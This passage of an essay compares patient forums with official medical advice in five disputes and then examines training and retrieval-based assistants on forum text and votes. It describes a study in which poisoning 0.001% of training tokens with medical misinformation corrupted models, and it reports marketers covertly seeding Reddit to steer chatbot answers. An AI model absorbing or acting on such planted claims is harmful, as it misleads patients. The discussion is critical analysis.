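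For someone who has taken an antidepressant for years, the most important question is whether longer use makes withdrawal worse. Moncrieff and colleagues say it does, but none of the recent meta-analyses found a significant link. In Henssler's studies of people treated for about a year or more, 35% had symptoms, close to the overall figure. The essay's psychiatrist tends to see the hardest withdrawals in patients who have taken the drug for many years, but considers the question open. There is even less evidence on lasting symptoms. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found only seven studies of symptoms that persisted for at least six weeks.

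Trials haven't settled how slowly people should taper off antidepressants. Zaccoletti, Mosconi and Gastaldon's *Comparison of antidepressant deprescribing strategies in individuals with clinically remitted depression* found that a slow taper with psychological support prevented relapse as well as staying on the drug did. The analysis covered 76 trials and 17,379 adults, and a slow taper without that support showed no advantage over stopping abruptly, according to Consultant360's *Slow Supported Antidepressant Taper Matches Continuation for Depression Relapse Prevention*. But The Mental Elf explains that "slow" meant anything longer than four weeks, so a six-week taper and a two-year taper would both count, and that the main outcome was relapse rather than withdrawal. The forum was right that some people need much longer than four weeks, but nobody has shown that cutting the dose by a tenth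 each month works better than, say, a six-month taper.

### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is a long-term illness that causes disabling fatigue. Many patients said that even slight exertion made them worse, sometimes a day or two later, and that recovery took far longer than it should, a pattern called post-exertional malaise. Patients often preferred pacing, or keeping activity within the limits the illness allows. For people with mild or moderate illness, NICE instead recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy in 2007. In graded exercise therapy, the patient increases activity in planned steps.

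The PACE trial, the largest test of these treatments, randomised 641 patients in the UK. All four groups received specialist medical care, and three also received either CBT, graded exercise or pacing. The patient charity Action for ME helped develop the pacing treatment, and its chief executive sat on the trial's management committee, according to *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*.

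In 2011 the investigators reported that 61% of the exercise group had improved in both fatigue and physical function, compared with 45% of people who had specialist care alone. CBT did about as well as exercise, and pacing was no better than specialist care alone. According to a later report, CBT and exercise each led to recovery in over a fifth of patients.

Patients noticed that the investigators had changed their definitions of success. For example, the original protocol required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100 for recovery, but the published analysis required only 60. Because the trial accepted people with scores up to 65, a participant could decline from 65 to 60 and still meet that part of the definition.

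Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, used freedom of information law to obtain the trial's data, then helped reanalyse it for *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018). Under the protocol's definitions, 21% of the exercise group improved overall, compared with 10% of the group given specialist care alone, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. About 4% of the exercise group and 3% of the specialist care group recovered.

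Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, stood by the original conclusions. Much of the disagreement is about what a protocol is for. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, say the investigators treat it as a plan they can improve as they go, while Wilshire and Kindlon see it as a contract. The investigators' view is reasonable when researchers can show that the results did not influence a change. But a change that makes the criteria for recovery this much easier to meet needs an unusually good justification.

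Critics also object that participants knew which treatment they were getting and that the main outcomes were questionnaires. A therapy that encourages people to worry less about their symptoms could change their answers without making them less ill. The exercise group did walk about 35 metres further in a six-minute test than people who had specialist care alone, but it had no such advantage in fitness or employment.

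The evidence on harm also conflicts. In surveys by patient charities, half or more of the people who had tried graded exercise typically said it made them worse. In the PACE trial, physical function worsened in 11% of the exercise group, 18% of the group given specialist care alone and 25% of the pacing group, according to *A scoping review of ‘Pacing’ for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*. People with bad experiences may be more likely to answer a charity's survey. However, PACE may have included people without typical post-exertional malaise, and its therapists may have been more careful than those in ordinary clinics.

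NICE reviewed the evidence again and rated it low or very low quality. In October 2021 it told clinicians not to offer programmes that use fixed increases in activity, and to offer CBT only to help people manage the illness, not as a cure. NICE had paused publication that August after medical bodies objected, and several members had left the committee.

Many specialists still reject NICE's decision to stop recommending graded exercise. PACE's three principal investigators and other clinicians argued in a published critique that post-exertional malaise had improved more with CBT and exercise than with the alternatives. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* answers that the trial had defined it merely as "feeling ill after exertion", which leaves out the delay and the slow recovery. NICE's decision seems sound given how weak the evidence is, but it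 doesn't follow that graded exercise harms most people who try it.

### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and a wrong dose can be dangerous within hours. In the mid-2010s, some of them connected a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and wrote software to control the pump. The software uses the sensor's readings, taken every few minutes, to predict glucose levels and adjust the insulin dose. Patients shared the code and instructions online under the slogan "We are not waiting" and reported steadier glucose and better sleep.

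Regulators had not approved these systems, so professional bodies had little basis for recommending them. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised devices after one user had an insulin overdose. The danger was real, but one case couldn't show whether the systems were riskier than managing insulin by hand.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, one of the home-built systems. Over six months, the share of time their glucose stayed in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no comparison group, and its users were not typical because they already had good glucose control when they started.

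The first randomised trial, CREATE, appeared in 2022. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes it as a 24-week trial at four sites in New Zealand that compared an open-source system with a sensor and pump that the user had to adjust. Among the 97 participants, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the open-source system and fell from 58% to 55% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis.

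Participants knew which system they had, but a sensor recorded the main outcome, so their expectations could have had little direct effect on it. The trial didn't show that home-built systems were better than commercial automated ones, and it was too small to rule out rare failures. Professional opinion had begun to change before the results came out, with an international group of clinicians publishing guidance on how to support users. In January 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop that the non-profit Tidepool had developed.

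### Opening veins to treat multiple sclerosis

In 2009 the Italian vascular surgeon Paolo Zamboni reported that people with multiple sclerosis (MS) often had narrowed veins draining the brain and spinal cord. He had widened the veins of 65 patients with a small balloon, and those with the relapsing form of the disease scored better on a test of function a year later. The study had no untreated group, and all the patients knew they had been treated.

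News of the "Liberation treatment" spread quickly through Facebook groups and videos in which patients described walking better or thinking more clearly. Patients campaigned for access, particularly in Canada, and some paid for the procedure abroad. Neurologists generally advised against it outside trials. Many patients saw this as indifference from doctors who had no cure to offer.

Other researchers mostly failed to find the high rates of narrowed veins that Zamboni had reported, according to *“Liberation treatment” for chronic cerebrospinal venous insufficiency in multiple sclerosis*. The review also describes one small randomised trial in which disease activity got worse, and serious adverse events after the procedure.

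Zamboni then led a larger trial, Brave Dreams, in which some patients had a sham procedure. *Efficacy and Safety of Extracranial Vein Angioplasty in Multiple Sclerosis* reports the results for 115 people with relapsing-remitting MS. After a year, function had improved in 42% of people who had the real procedure and 49% of those who had the sham. People who had the real procedure tended to be free of new brain lesions more often, but their average number of lesions was not significantly lower. The researchers concluded that they could not recommend the procedure. A Canadian trial with 104 participants also found no benefit.

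Nearly half the sham group improved, which helps explain the videos. MS relapses often get better on their own, so the patients who said they were walking better may well have been, though not for the reason they believed.

Interest in the treatment faded, and professional advice changed little. Patients spread the claim, but it began with a doctor and a published study. A developer who excluded all forum posts but kept early medical papers would still have included the claim.

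### Lithium for ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement and usually kills within a few years. In 2008 Italian researchers reported that lithium slowed the disease in 16 patients, compared with 28 who took only riluzole, the standard drug. Lithium was already on sale for bipolar disorder, so many patients asked their doctors for it. Neurologists had little reason to make it standard care after one small study, but patients could reasonably answer that they might die before a larger one was finished.

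Within six months, 160 patients were tracking their progress, lithium levels and side effects together online, according to *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?*. Many people with ALS also used PatientsLikeMe to record their scores on a standard clinical questionnaire about tasks such as speaking, swallowing and walking.

Researchers at PatientsLikeMe published an analysis of these scores in 2011. They matched 149 people who took lithium with 447 who didn't but whose scores had been falling in a similar way before the treatment began. Comparing the lithium group with everyone else could have misled them, because people who decline slowly have more time to find a doctor willing to prescribe it. After 12 months, lithium had made no difference to how fast the disease progressed.

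Randomised trials reached the same conclusion. The largest British one, *Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013), compared lithium with a placebo in 214 participants at ten centres. After 18 months, 50% of those on lithium and 59% of those on placebo were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Meta-analysis of pharmacogenetic interactions in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis clinical trials* later found a possible benefit in a small group with a particular genetic variant, but confirming it would require a separate trial.

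The patients had good reason to hope for a different result, but their data still gave the right one. That answer came from dated scores and a careful comparison. The discussion threads from 2008 alone would mostly have shown how much people wanted lithium to work. Patient communities can also get in the way of research, as when some ALS patients in randomised trials pooled their side effects online to work out who was taking the real drug.

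### What separates the cases

| Dispute | What patients reported or claimed | Main comparison | What it found | Who changed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant withdrawal | Harm from short tapers | Trials of stopping a drug or placebo, mostly after short use | Withdrawal is real, but experts dispute how common it is | Royal College of Psychiatrists, then NICE |
| Graded exercise for ME/CFS | Harm from the recommended treatment | PACE, 641 people, not blinded | Modest benefit or little, depending on the definitions | NICE, but not many of the treatment's supporters |
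| Home-built insulin systems | Better glucose control | CREATE, 97 people | 14 points more time in range | Regulators and many clinicians |
| Vein-opening for MS | Recovery of function | Brave Dreams, 115 people, with a sham procedure | No functional benefit | Many of the patients who had wanted it |
| Lithium for ALS | Slower decline | 149 users and 447 matched patients, then trials | No benefit overall | Patients who had hoped it would work |

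Personal accounts are better at revealing harms than at proving benefits, but people with diabetes were right about a benefit. They could see their glucose change within hours, and they could switch the system off and compare. People with MS, by contrast, had to judge a slow, fluctuating illness by how they felt. ME/CFS falls somewhere between, since a setback two days after a walk is harder to attribute to the walk than a brain zap is to a missed dose.

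The lithium and vein cases each began when doctors published a small, promising study that people with an incurable disease wanted to believe. People with ALS had recorded the same measurements whether or not they took lithium, so researchers could compare the two groups. The MS videos allowed no such comparison because they came only from people who had had the procedure.

Researchers and companies, like patients, can want something to be true. Researchers can become attached to a therapy they have spent years developing, and companies have a financial interest in withdrawal being mild. Moncrieff and colleagues found that 96% of the participants behind Henssler's 31% figure came from studies with definite or probable industry funding. Some people on the patients' side have interests too. Framer advises a tapering service, and someone who has had a dreadful withdrawal may not want to hear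 that some of it was relapse. Zamboni had strong reasons to want his treatment to work, but he ran a trial with a sham procedure and published the disappointing result.

These five cases do not show how often patient communities are right, because people remember disputes in which patients overturned official advice or made a spectacular mistake, and forget the thousands of forum remedies that nobody tested. Any estimate would also depend on which cases were included. It would fall with the addition of laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that patients campaigned for in the 1970s, and rise with the addition of vaginal mesh, whose harms many doctors dismissed. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list a forum's claims on a given date, before anyone knew the answers, and then follow up on all of them.

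### What an assistant would have said

An assistant trained only on the professional advice of the time, or only on what most forum members said, would probably have given these answers.

| Question | Professional advice only | Forum only |
|---|---|---|
| How fast should I stop my antidepressant? (2015) | Over about four weeks | By a tenth of the current dose each month |
| Should I exercise more with ME/CFS? (2015) | Yes, in planned steps | No, stay within your limits |
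| Should I build my own insulin system? (2019) | No, use an authorised device | Yes, and here are the instructions |
| Should I have my veins opened for MS? (2010) | Not outside a trial | Yes, and here are some clinics abroad |
| Should I take lithium for ALS? (2008) | Not on the strength of one small study | It may be worth trying, and keep a record |

An assistant that followed professional advice would have done better than one that followed the forum on vein procedures and lithium, but worse on insulin. On antidepressants, each would have given everyone a single tapering schedule, too fast for some people or too slow for others. Some of these mistakes are easier to reverse than others. Someone whose taper is too slow can usually speed it up, but someone injured by an unnecessary vein procedure can't undo the injury.

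Both assistants would also have sounded too sure. In 2015, hardly anyone had studied tapering in people who had taken the drugs for years. The guideline gave a normal period and forum members gave a rule that had worked for them, but neither source mentioned how little research there was.

The date of the training data would have mattered as well. An assistant that followed only guidelines would have given someone with ME/CFS NICE's old advice on graded exercise on 28 October 2021, and the opposite advice two days later if the developer had updated it promptly. NICE had reconsidered studies that were mostly years old, and no large new trial had come out that week. A model trained on the previous 14 years of medical articles could easily have kept recommending graded exercise.

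An assistant trained on old forum posts has a similar problem. People wrote eagerly about vein surgery in 2010, but many of those it disappointed probably stopped posting. The full archive would therefore contain far more hopeful posts than retractions, even though most of the community had lost interest in the surgery.

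## Training models on patient community text and votes

A developer can train a model to imitate members' replies and use their votes to judge which replies are better. Collecting this data takes little extra work because the members have already written the replies and voted on them. But neither the replies nor the votes contain much information about whether the advice worked.

### Imitating replies

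To fine-tune a model on forum text, the developer first splits threads into question-and-reply pairs. A program deletes spam, very short replies, and names and other identifying details. During training, the model predicts each reply one token at a time. If it gives the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

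Suppose a forum member wrote "cut your dose by a tenth", but the model gave "half" the highest probability and "tenth" only 0.05. The penalty is about 3.0. After training on many similar replies, the model might give "tenth" a probability of 0.6, which lowers the penalty to about 0.5. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the advice is correct, so training on replies from a psychiatrist who tells patients to halve the dose would have taught the model to predict "half".

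For *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on replies from doctors. They started with LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, and trained it on 52,000 general instructions so that it could hold a conversation. They then trained it on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation site, after removing wrong answers by hand. The second round of training took three hours on six processors. The model is long out of date, but developers still follow much the same steps.

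To test ChatDoctor, the researchers gave it questions from another consultation site and measured how similar its replies were in meaning to those of the site's doctors. It scored 0.845, compared with 0.841 for ChatGPT. The difference is tiny, and the score measures resemblance to what one doctor wrote, not whether either reply was right. In one case, a person with a history of retinal detachment wrote from a jungle that one eye had gone blurry. The doctor told them to rush to an emergency department. ChatDoctor's reply also raised the possibility of a retinal problem and mentioned prompt treatment, but it differed on the most important point, how urgently to get care, recommending an ophthalmologist visit "soon".

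### Doctors' replies and peers' replies

Doctors' replies are hard to tell from laypeople's by their wording. For *MedRedQA for Medical Consumer Question Answering*, Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues (2023) collected posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can ask a medical question and both doctors and laypeople answer. Verified medical professionals wrote only 20% of the responses. Doctors' comments were slightly shorter than laypeople's, and the two groups' vocabularies overlapped by 89%, differing mainly in medical terms. Both groups most often told people to see a doctor.

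The researchers therefore relied on the forum's labels for verified physicians. For each question, they kept the physician's comment with the highest score from members' votes, which left 51,000 question-answer pairs.

Support group peers probably differ more from doctors than the laypeople on AskDocs do. On the breast cancer boards described earlier, patients often made recommendations by telling their own stories, which clinicians on the ask-the-doctor board never did. A model that imitates these stories will produce false claims of personal experience.

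One way to reduce this problem is to have another model rewrite the replies. In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 4,455 posts from Reddit mental health forums, each with at least three comments. GPT-4.1 merged the comments on each post into a single reply, and the researchers trained three small models on these replies. They then measured the share of each model's recommendations that closely matched those forum members had made in similar threads. This share rose from 30% to 47% for Qwen 3-4B and from 32% to 50% for Gemma 4, but only from 46% to 48% for MediPhi, a medical model.

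The gains varied by forum, and MediPhi matched members slightly less well than before on forums about mood disorders. Training also shifted the models' advice towards practical steps and away from ways to soothe distress, though a person who is frightened during a taper might want both.

Merging comments can also hide disagreement. Chandra and colleagues left out comments that Reddit marks as controversial, meaning those with similar numbers of upvotes and downvotes. In a thread about tapering, the omitted comment might be from someone who stopped in six weeks without trouble, and the merged reply would then make the group seem more united than it was.

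### Turning votes into scores

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, built for training reward models, contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums. Each comparison pairs two replies to the same post and records which one members preferred. AskDocs supplied 7,219 of the comparisons, or just under 2%.

Earlier replies have more time to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair of replies only if the later one had the higher score. Suppose someone asks how fast to stop sertraline, and one reply appears at nine o'clock and another at eleven. If the later reply has 90 points and the earlier one has 40, the later one counts as preferred. If the scores are reversed, the researchers leave the pair out, since the earlier reply may have scored higher only because it was posted first.

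A reward model learns from these pairs to give each reply a score, r. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one reply to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model scores reply a at 2.0 and reply b at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that members prefer reply a. If they did prefer reply a, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, and the scores barely change. If they preferred reply b, the penalty is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, and the training program makes a much larger change, lowering reply a's score and raising reply b's.

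Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The comparisons therefore can't show that every reply in a thread is bad. If all the replies tell someone to taper off paroxetine by skipping days, one of them still ranks highest.

A simple comparison also ignores the margin. A reply that wins by 91 points to 90 counts as much as one that wins by 900 to 10. *VPO* (2024) uses the vote totals to set a target probability for each pair, so a narrow win can count as weaker evidence than a wide one.

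Researchers still use this kind of data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on four of the Stanford forums, none of them medical. AskDocs is also part of *SHP-2*, a larger successor dataset from Stanford NLP.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same formula to the assistant itself. A reply's score becomes β ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the assistant now gives the reply, p₀ is the probability before this training, and β is a number the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The scores then differ by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, and the formula gives a probability of 0.61 for the observed preference. Training raises this probability by making preferred replies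 more likely relative to rejected ones.

### What votes measure

Stanford's researchers warn that the preferred reply in their data is "not necessarily the more factual one". Members can see a comment's current score when they vote, and a high score attracts more upvotes. The timing rule doesn't correct for this. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that the replies' relative lengths also help predict which reply is preferred. People also upvote jokes, kind words and opinions they already hold.

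Suppose, in a simplified example, that accuracy adds 1 point to a reply's score with readers and sharing their anger at doctors adds 2. A calm, accurate reply about tapering scores 1, and an angry reply with bad advice scores 2. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that readers prefer the angry reply. A reward model that learned this would predict readers' preferences accurately but still steer an assistant towards bad advice.

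Voters may also value different things from the person who asked. Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *RedditESS*, labelled 8,503 comments from mental health forums in several ways. The share of comments that counted as supportive was 84% when judged by votes, but only 46% when judged by the original poster's reply to the comment. So at least 38% of the comments passed on votes but failed on the poster's reply. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, since a comment needed only one upvote from another member to pass on votes, while the poster's reply had to express thanks and have a very positive tone. A grateful reply shows that the poster liked the comment, but not that it helped.

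Downvotes are also hard to interpret. Chandra and colleagues tried using downvoted comments as examples of bad replies but found them unreliable, so they had GPT-4.1 write bad replies based on 11 kinds of unhelpful support, such as dismissing someone's feelings.

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes more directly. They trained Mistral-7B, another small model, on well-received replies from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They then applied DPO to 4,390 pairs of replies. The preferred replies were among the highest-scoring, and the rejected ones either had low scores or came from an earlier stage of the model. Paid raters gave the resulting model 4.47 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.52 for GPT-5-nano and 3.15 for replies by forum members.

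The model therefore did much better than the community it had learned from. It's unclear how much the votes contributed, because Mistral could already write politely and the raters didn't see replies it wrote before the training. On a separate test of 100 counselling questions, the model scored 0.10 for unsolicited medical advice and GPT-4 scored 0.01 (lower is better). The model may have learned this from the forum. Kim and colleagues note that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders, and they recommend combining votes with direct human ratings and expert review. They also suggest using the model to help members write replies, not to answer people in distress by itself.

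Developers can avoid votes by generating pairs of preferred and rejected replies, but then the model learns whatever differs between them. In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a kind and accurate assistant for people caring for relatives with dementia. They took questions partly from caregivers' forums and asked a model to write two answers to each. They asked for simple language, a friendly tone and no prescribing in the preferred answer, and for complex language, a rude tone and prescribing in the rejected one. Both sets of instructions asked for accurate terminology. A model trained on these pairs could therefore learn to pick the preferred answer from its tone alone, without learning anything about dementia.

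### Models of six dieting communities

*Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a model can take on a community's beliefs. The researchers wanted to study online communities, not to advise patients. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, and identified six communities based on who retweeted whom. One promoted eating disorders, and another strongly opposed that community.

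The researchers took up to 10,000 tweets from each community, although two had only about 3,000. They paired each tweet with a general instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and added 52,000 ordinary training examples so the models could still follow other instructions. They then trained a separate copy of Llama-3 for each community.

To check how closely the tuned models resembled their communities, they had each tuned model write tweets on 27 topics that seldom appeared in its training tweets. An annotator with expertise in eating disorders on social media compared these with tweets from an untuned model that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. The annotator judged the tuned model's tweet closer to the community's in 248 of 300 comparisons.

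Finally, the researchers gave the models questions from a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. They asked each question 50 times and used the most common answer. Five of the answers make up a weight-concern score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more concern. The table also shows three yes-or-no signs of risk.

| Community the model learned from | Weight-concern score | Weight matters more than most things | At least moderately afraid of a small weight gain | Reports several extreme methods of weight control |
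|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes eating disorders | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keto and other diets | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body image | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Opposes the community that promotes eating disorders | 13.3 | No | No | No |

The models had learned from tweets, yet the attitudes in those tweets carried over to their answers on a medical questionnaire. Similarly, a developer who tunes an assistant on tapering posts, hoping only to teach it about small doses, might also change how it answers questions about whether to trust a psychiatrist.

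The scores don't measure the health of the people in these communities, because only the models answered the questionnaire. A model has no body weight, so its answers are imitation. Small differences, such as 15.0 versus 13.3, may mean nothing, but the gap between 45.0 and 13.3 is large and fits what the communities wrote about. The result for the diet community is perhaps more worrying for developers, because they could easily mistake its forums for a source of ordinary health advice.

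### Fidelity and benefit

The researchers wanted a model that faithfully copied the community that promotes eating disorders, and they succeeded. Its advice would be dangerous for anyone with an eating disorder, including the community's own members. How closely a model reproduces what a community says (its fidelity) is therefore separate from whether people are better off for using it (its benefit).

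Most of the measures in these studies assess fidelity. ChatDoctor's score measures how closely it resembles doctors, the match with Reddit recommendations measures how closely a model resembles forum members, and a reward model's accuracy measures how well it predicts votes. Chandra and colleagues state that a better score on their test is not evidence that a model is safe or effective. The raters in the study of r/SuicideWatch came closer to judging benefit, but they rated how replies looked to them and did not follow up the people who received them.

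People who favour training on patient communities can reply that this is an argument for choosing better communities. Chu and colleagues' own results support that reply, since the models of the body-image community and of the community opposed to eating-disorder promotion showed none of the three signs of risk. Kim and colleagues chose r/SuicideWatch partly because it has strong moderation and norms against judging people. They warn that votes could reinforce harmful behaviour in a community that rewards it.

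This is a good reply, and a developer should probably spend more effort on choosing the community than on choosing the training method. But the developer needs a standard from outside the community to judge whether it is healthy, and in medicine that standard will often come from clinicians. A community can also hold sound views but express them in a way that nobody would want from an assistant. For example, of the six groups of tweets, those from opponents of eating-disorder promotion were the most toxic, according to an automated measure.

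Even a kind, well-moderated withdrawal group devoted to recovery can have selection bias. A faithful model of the group could explain brain zaps and how to measure a small dose with a syringe, but it might also recommend a taper of more than three years to someone who has taken an antidepressant for two months. Developers can train on several objectives at once to limit such errors, but they first have to decide which of the community's habits are errors.

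### False statements in training text

Forum text can also influence a model without a developer choosing to include it, because pretraining data often includes large parts of the open web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how much false text it takes to do harm by replacing some of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors. These models still did about as well as undamaged ones on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

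That share is one token in 100,000. In a training set of a trillion tokens, about the size used for LLaMA, it comes to 10 million tokens, or 200,000 comments of 50 tokens each, which a few busy forums could easily produce. But the researchers were simulating an attack with deliberately false text, whereas ordinary forum errors are scattered across many subjects, often beside accurate posts or corrections. Alber and colleagues also found that most of the medical concepts in The Pile came from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, not from general websites. The experiment shows that small amounts of false text can matter, but it doesn't measure how much harm forums do.

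Errors can also be accidental, and they can come from sources other than patients. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* lists outdated online information as another source of biased answers. For example, NICE's old tapering advice must still appear on many respectable web pages.

*How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial written from a clinical perspective, recommends removing any training example with harmful content. This is sensible for a post that tells people to stop an antidepressant overnight, but riskier where the professional standard is itself in doubt. In 2015, a careful reviewer who followed NICE could have deleted posts recommending year-long tapers as misinformation. The model would then have lost advice that the Royal College of Psychiatrists later accepted for some patients. It would be safer to delete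 claims that good evidence contradicts and keep disputed ones, noting who disputes them.

### Consent to training

Most of the patients whose words went into these datasets never agreed to their use. Li and colleagues declared that their study involved no human participants, although it used about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors. An ethics board classified the work by Chandra and colleagues as research without human subjects because the posts were public and the researchers had no contact with the posters. Kim and colleagues asked their paid raters for informed consent and told them that the material might be upsetting, but did not ask the r/SuicideWatch users who had written it for consent.

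The case for training on patients' posts without asking the people who wrote them is that anyone can read the posts, researchers can remove names, and contacting hundreds of thousands of people would be impractical. Patients might also benefit from an assistant that understands their condition. Reddit's terms permit some copying, but Stanford's researchers acknowledge that users own what they write and that the research team collected it without a written agreement with Reddit.

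One objection to training on community text is that people wrote it for a particular audience. Someone who describes a bad withdrawal to help a stranger has not obviously agreed to help a company build a product. Chu and colleagues point out that in many of the tweets they collected, people disclosed diagnoses or personal struggles on the assumption that they were anonymous, when someone could piece together who they were. They also worry that people who expect to be watched will censor themselves or leave. If a withdrawal group lost members for this reason, it would be worse off even if the assistant were excellent.

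Researchers have taken some precautions. Chandra and colleagues plan to release the identification numbers of posts instead of their text, and Nguyen and colleagues removed posts that people had deleted and posts from closed accounts. Neither step removes what a model has already learned from a post that a person later deletes.

A developer could instead ask a forum's moderators for permission, explain the plan to members, and use only the posts of people who agree. This would be fairer but would introduce another selection bias, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. It may also be too late to get consent for some of the most useful archives. Surviving Antidepressants is already read-only, and many of the people who described their tapers there may never see a request.

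## Retrieving and summarising patient posts

A developer can keep patients' posts in a searchable collection and have the assistant search it when someone asks a question, instead of training a model on the posts. As with retrieval from guidelines, this makes sources easier to name and remove. But the assistant has to turn many posts into an answer within seconds, and each step can distort what patients wrote.

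### From posts to an answer

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer the tapering question using posts from a withdrawal forum. The developer first has to select which posts the assistant may search. Including every post lets in spam, so developers tend to filter by subject, community or popularity.

According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking subreddit say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up their claims. Marketers call this AI-engine optimisation, and PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* explains that they target busy threads, which AI systems weight most heavily. A filter that selects popular posts could therefore let in this covert marketing.

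The system then fetches the posts that best match the question. It usually converts the question and each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If q is the list for the question and d the list for a post, their cosine similarity is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system might keep the ten posts with the highest scores. A high score means a post is about the right subject, but it doesn't mean the post is correct or that its writer resembles the person asking. "Skipping days got me off paroxetine" and "skipping days on paroxetine was a disaster" would probably both score well for a question about skipping days. If the user doesn't name a drug, the closest posts may come from someone who took fluoxetine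 for two months and someone who took paroxetine for twelve years.

Next, the system groups the posts into themes, such as "go slowly" or "use a liquid". A theme can look like a consensus when it only describes the posts the search found. If six of the ten fetched posts recommend cutting the dose by a tenth, the summary "most people taper slowly" describes only six people. The search can also miss corrections, because a reply such as "Please don't, that put me in hospital" contains hardly any words about tapering and may not match the question.

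A model then summarises each group in a sentence or two, and tends to drop conditions and doubts. For example, three people might write that they stopped in four weeks after taking the drug for less than six months. The summary "some people stop in four weeks without problems" leaves out how long they had taken the drug, which is the detail that matters most to a long-term user.

Finally, the assistant cites the posts it summarised. A link lets readers open the full thread, but it also sends strangers to a post that its author wrote for a small group. If a sentence merges six posts but links to only one, readers may think that post supports the whole sentence.

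### What People Suggest

In March 2025 Google launched What People Suggest, a search feature. Google said in *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* that people come to Search for expert information but also value hearing from others with similar experiences. The feature used AI to sort online discussions into "easy-to-understand themes". It ran on mobile phones in the US and drew on sites such as Reddit, Quora and X, according to TechSpot's *Google quietly removes AI health search tool*.

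In Google's example, someone with arthritis wanted to know how others with the condition exercise. That question suits the format because other patients know what they can manage on a bad day, and most of their tips will do little harm. A search for how to stop an antidepressant would have been a harder test. Engadget's *Google is using AI to display crowdsourced medical information* noted at the launch that Google didn't explain how it would keep misinformation out of the panel.

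According to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*, the Guardian reported in March 2026 that Google had quietly removed the feature, citing three people familiar with the decision, and a Google spokesperson confirmed the removal. In replies to the newspaper that MedicalBrief reprinted, the spokesperson said Google had switched the feature off months earlier to simplify the results page, and that this "had nothing to do with the quality or safety of the feature". Google also said it had announced the simplification publicly, but the November 2025 blog post it pointed to doesn't mention What People Suggest.

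eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reported that critics had objected to the material because it came from forums and social posts instead of medical professionals. Google also faced complaints about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. Engadget's launch report noted that these could still be bizarrely wrong. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that Google was playing down warnings that its health summaries might contain mistakes.

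There's no direct evidence that safety played a part in the panel's removal, though the timing makes it easy to suspect. None of these reports includes a measure of the panel's accuracy, so its removal is also poor evidence about whether summaries of patients' posts can work. Google told The Guardian that it still helps people find first-person accounts in forums.

### Reddit Answers

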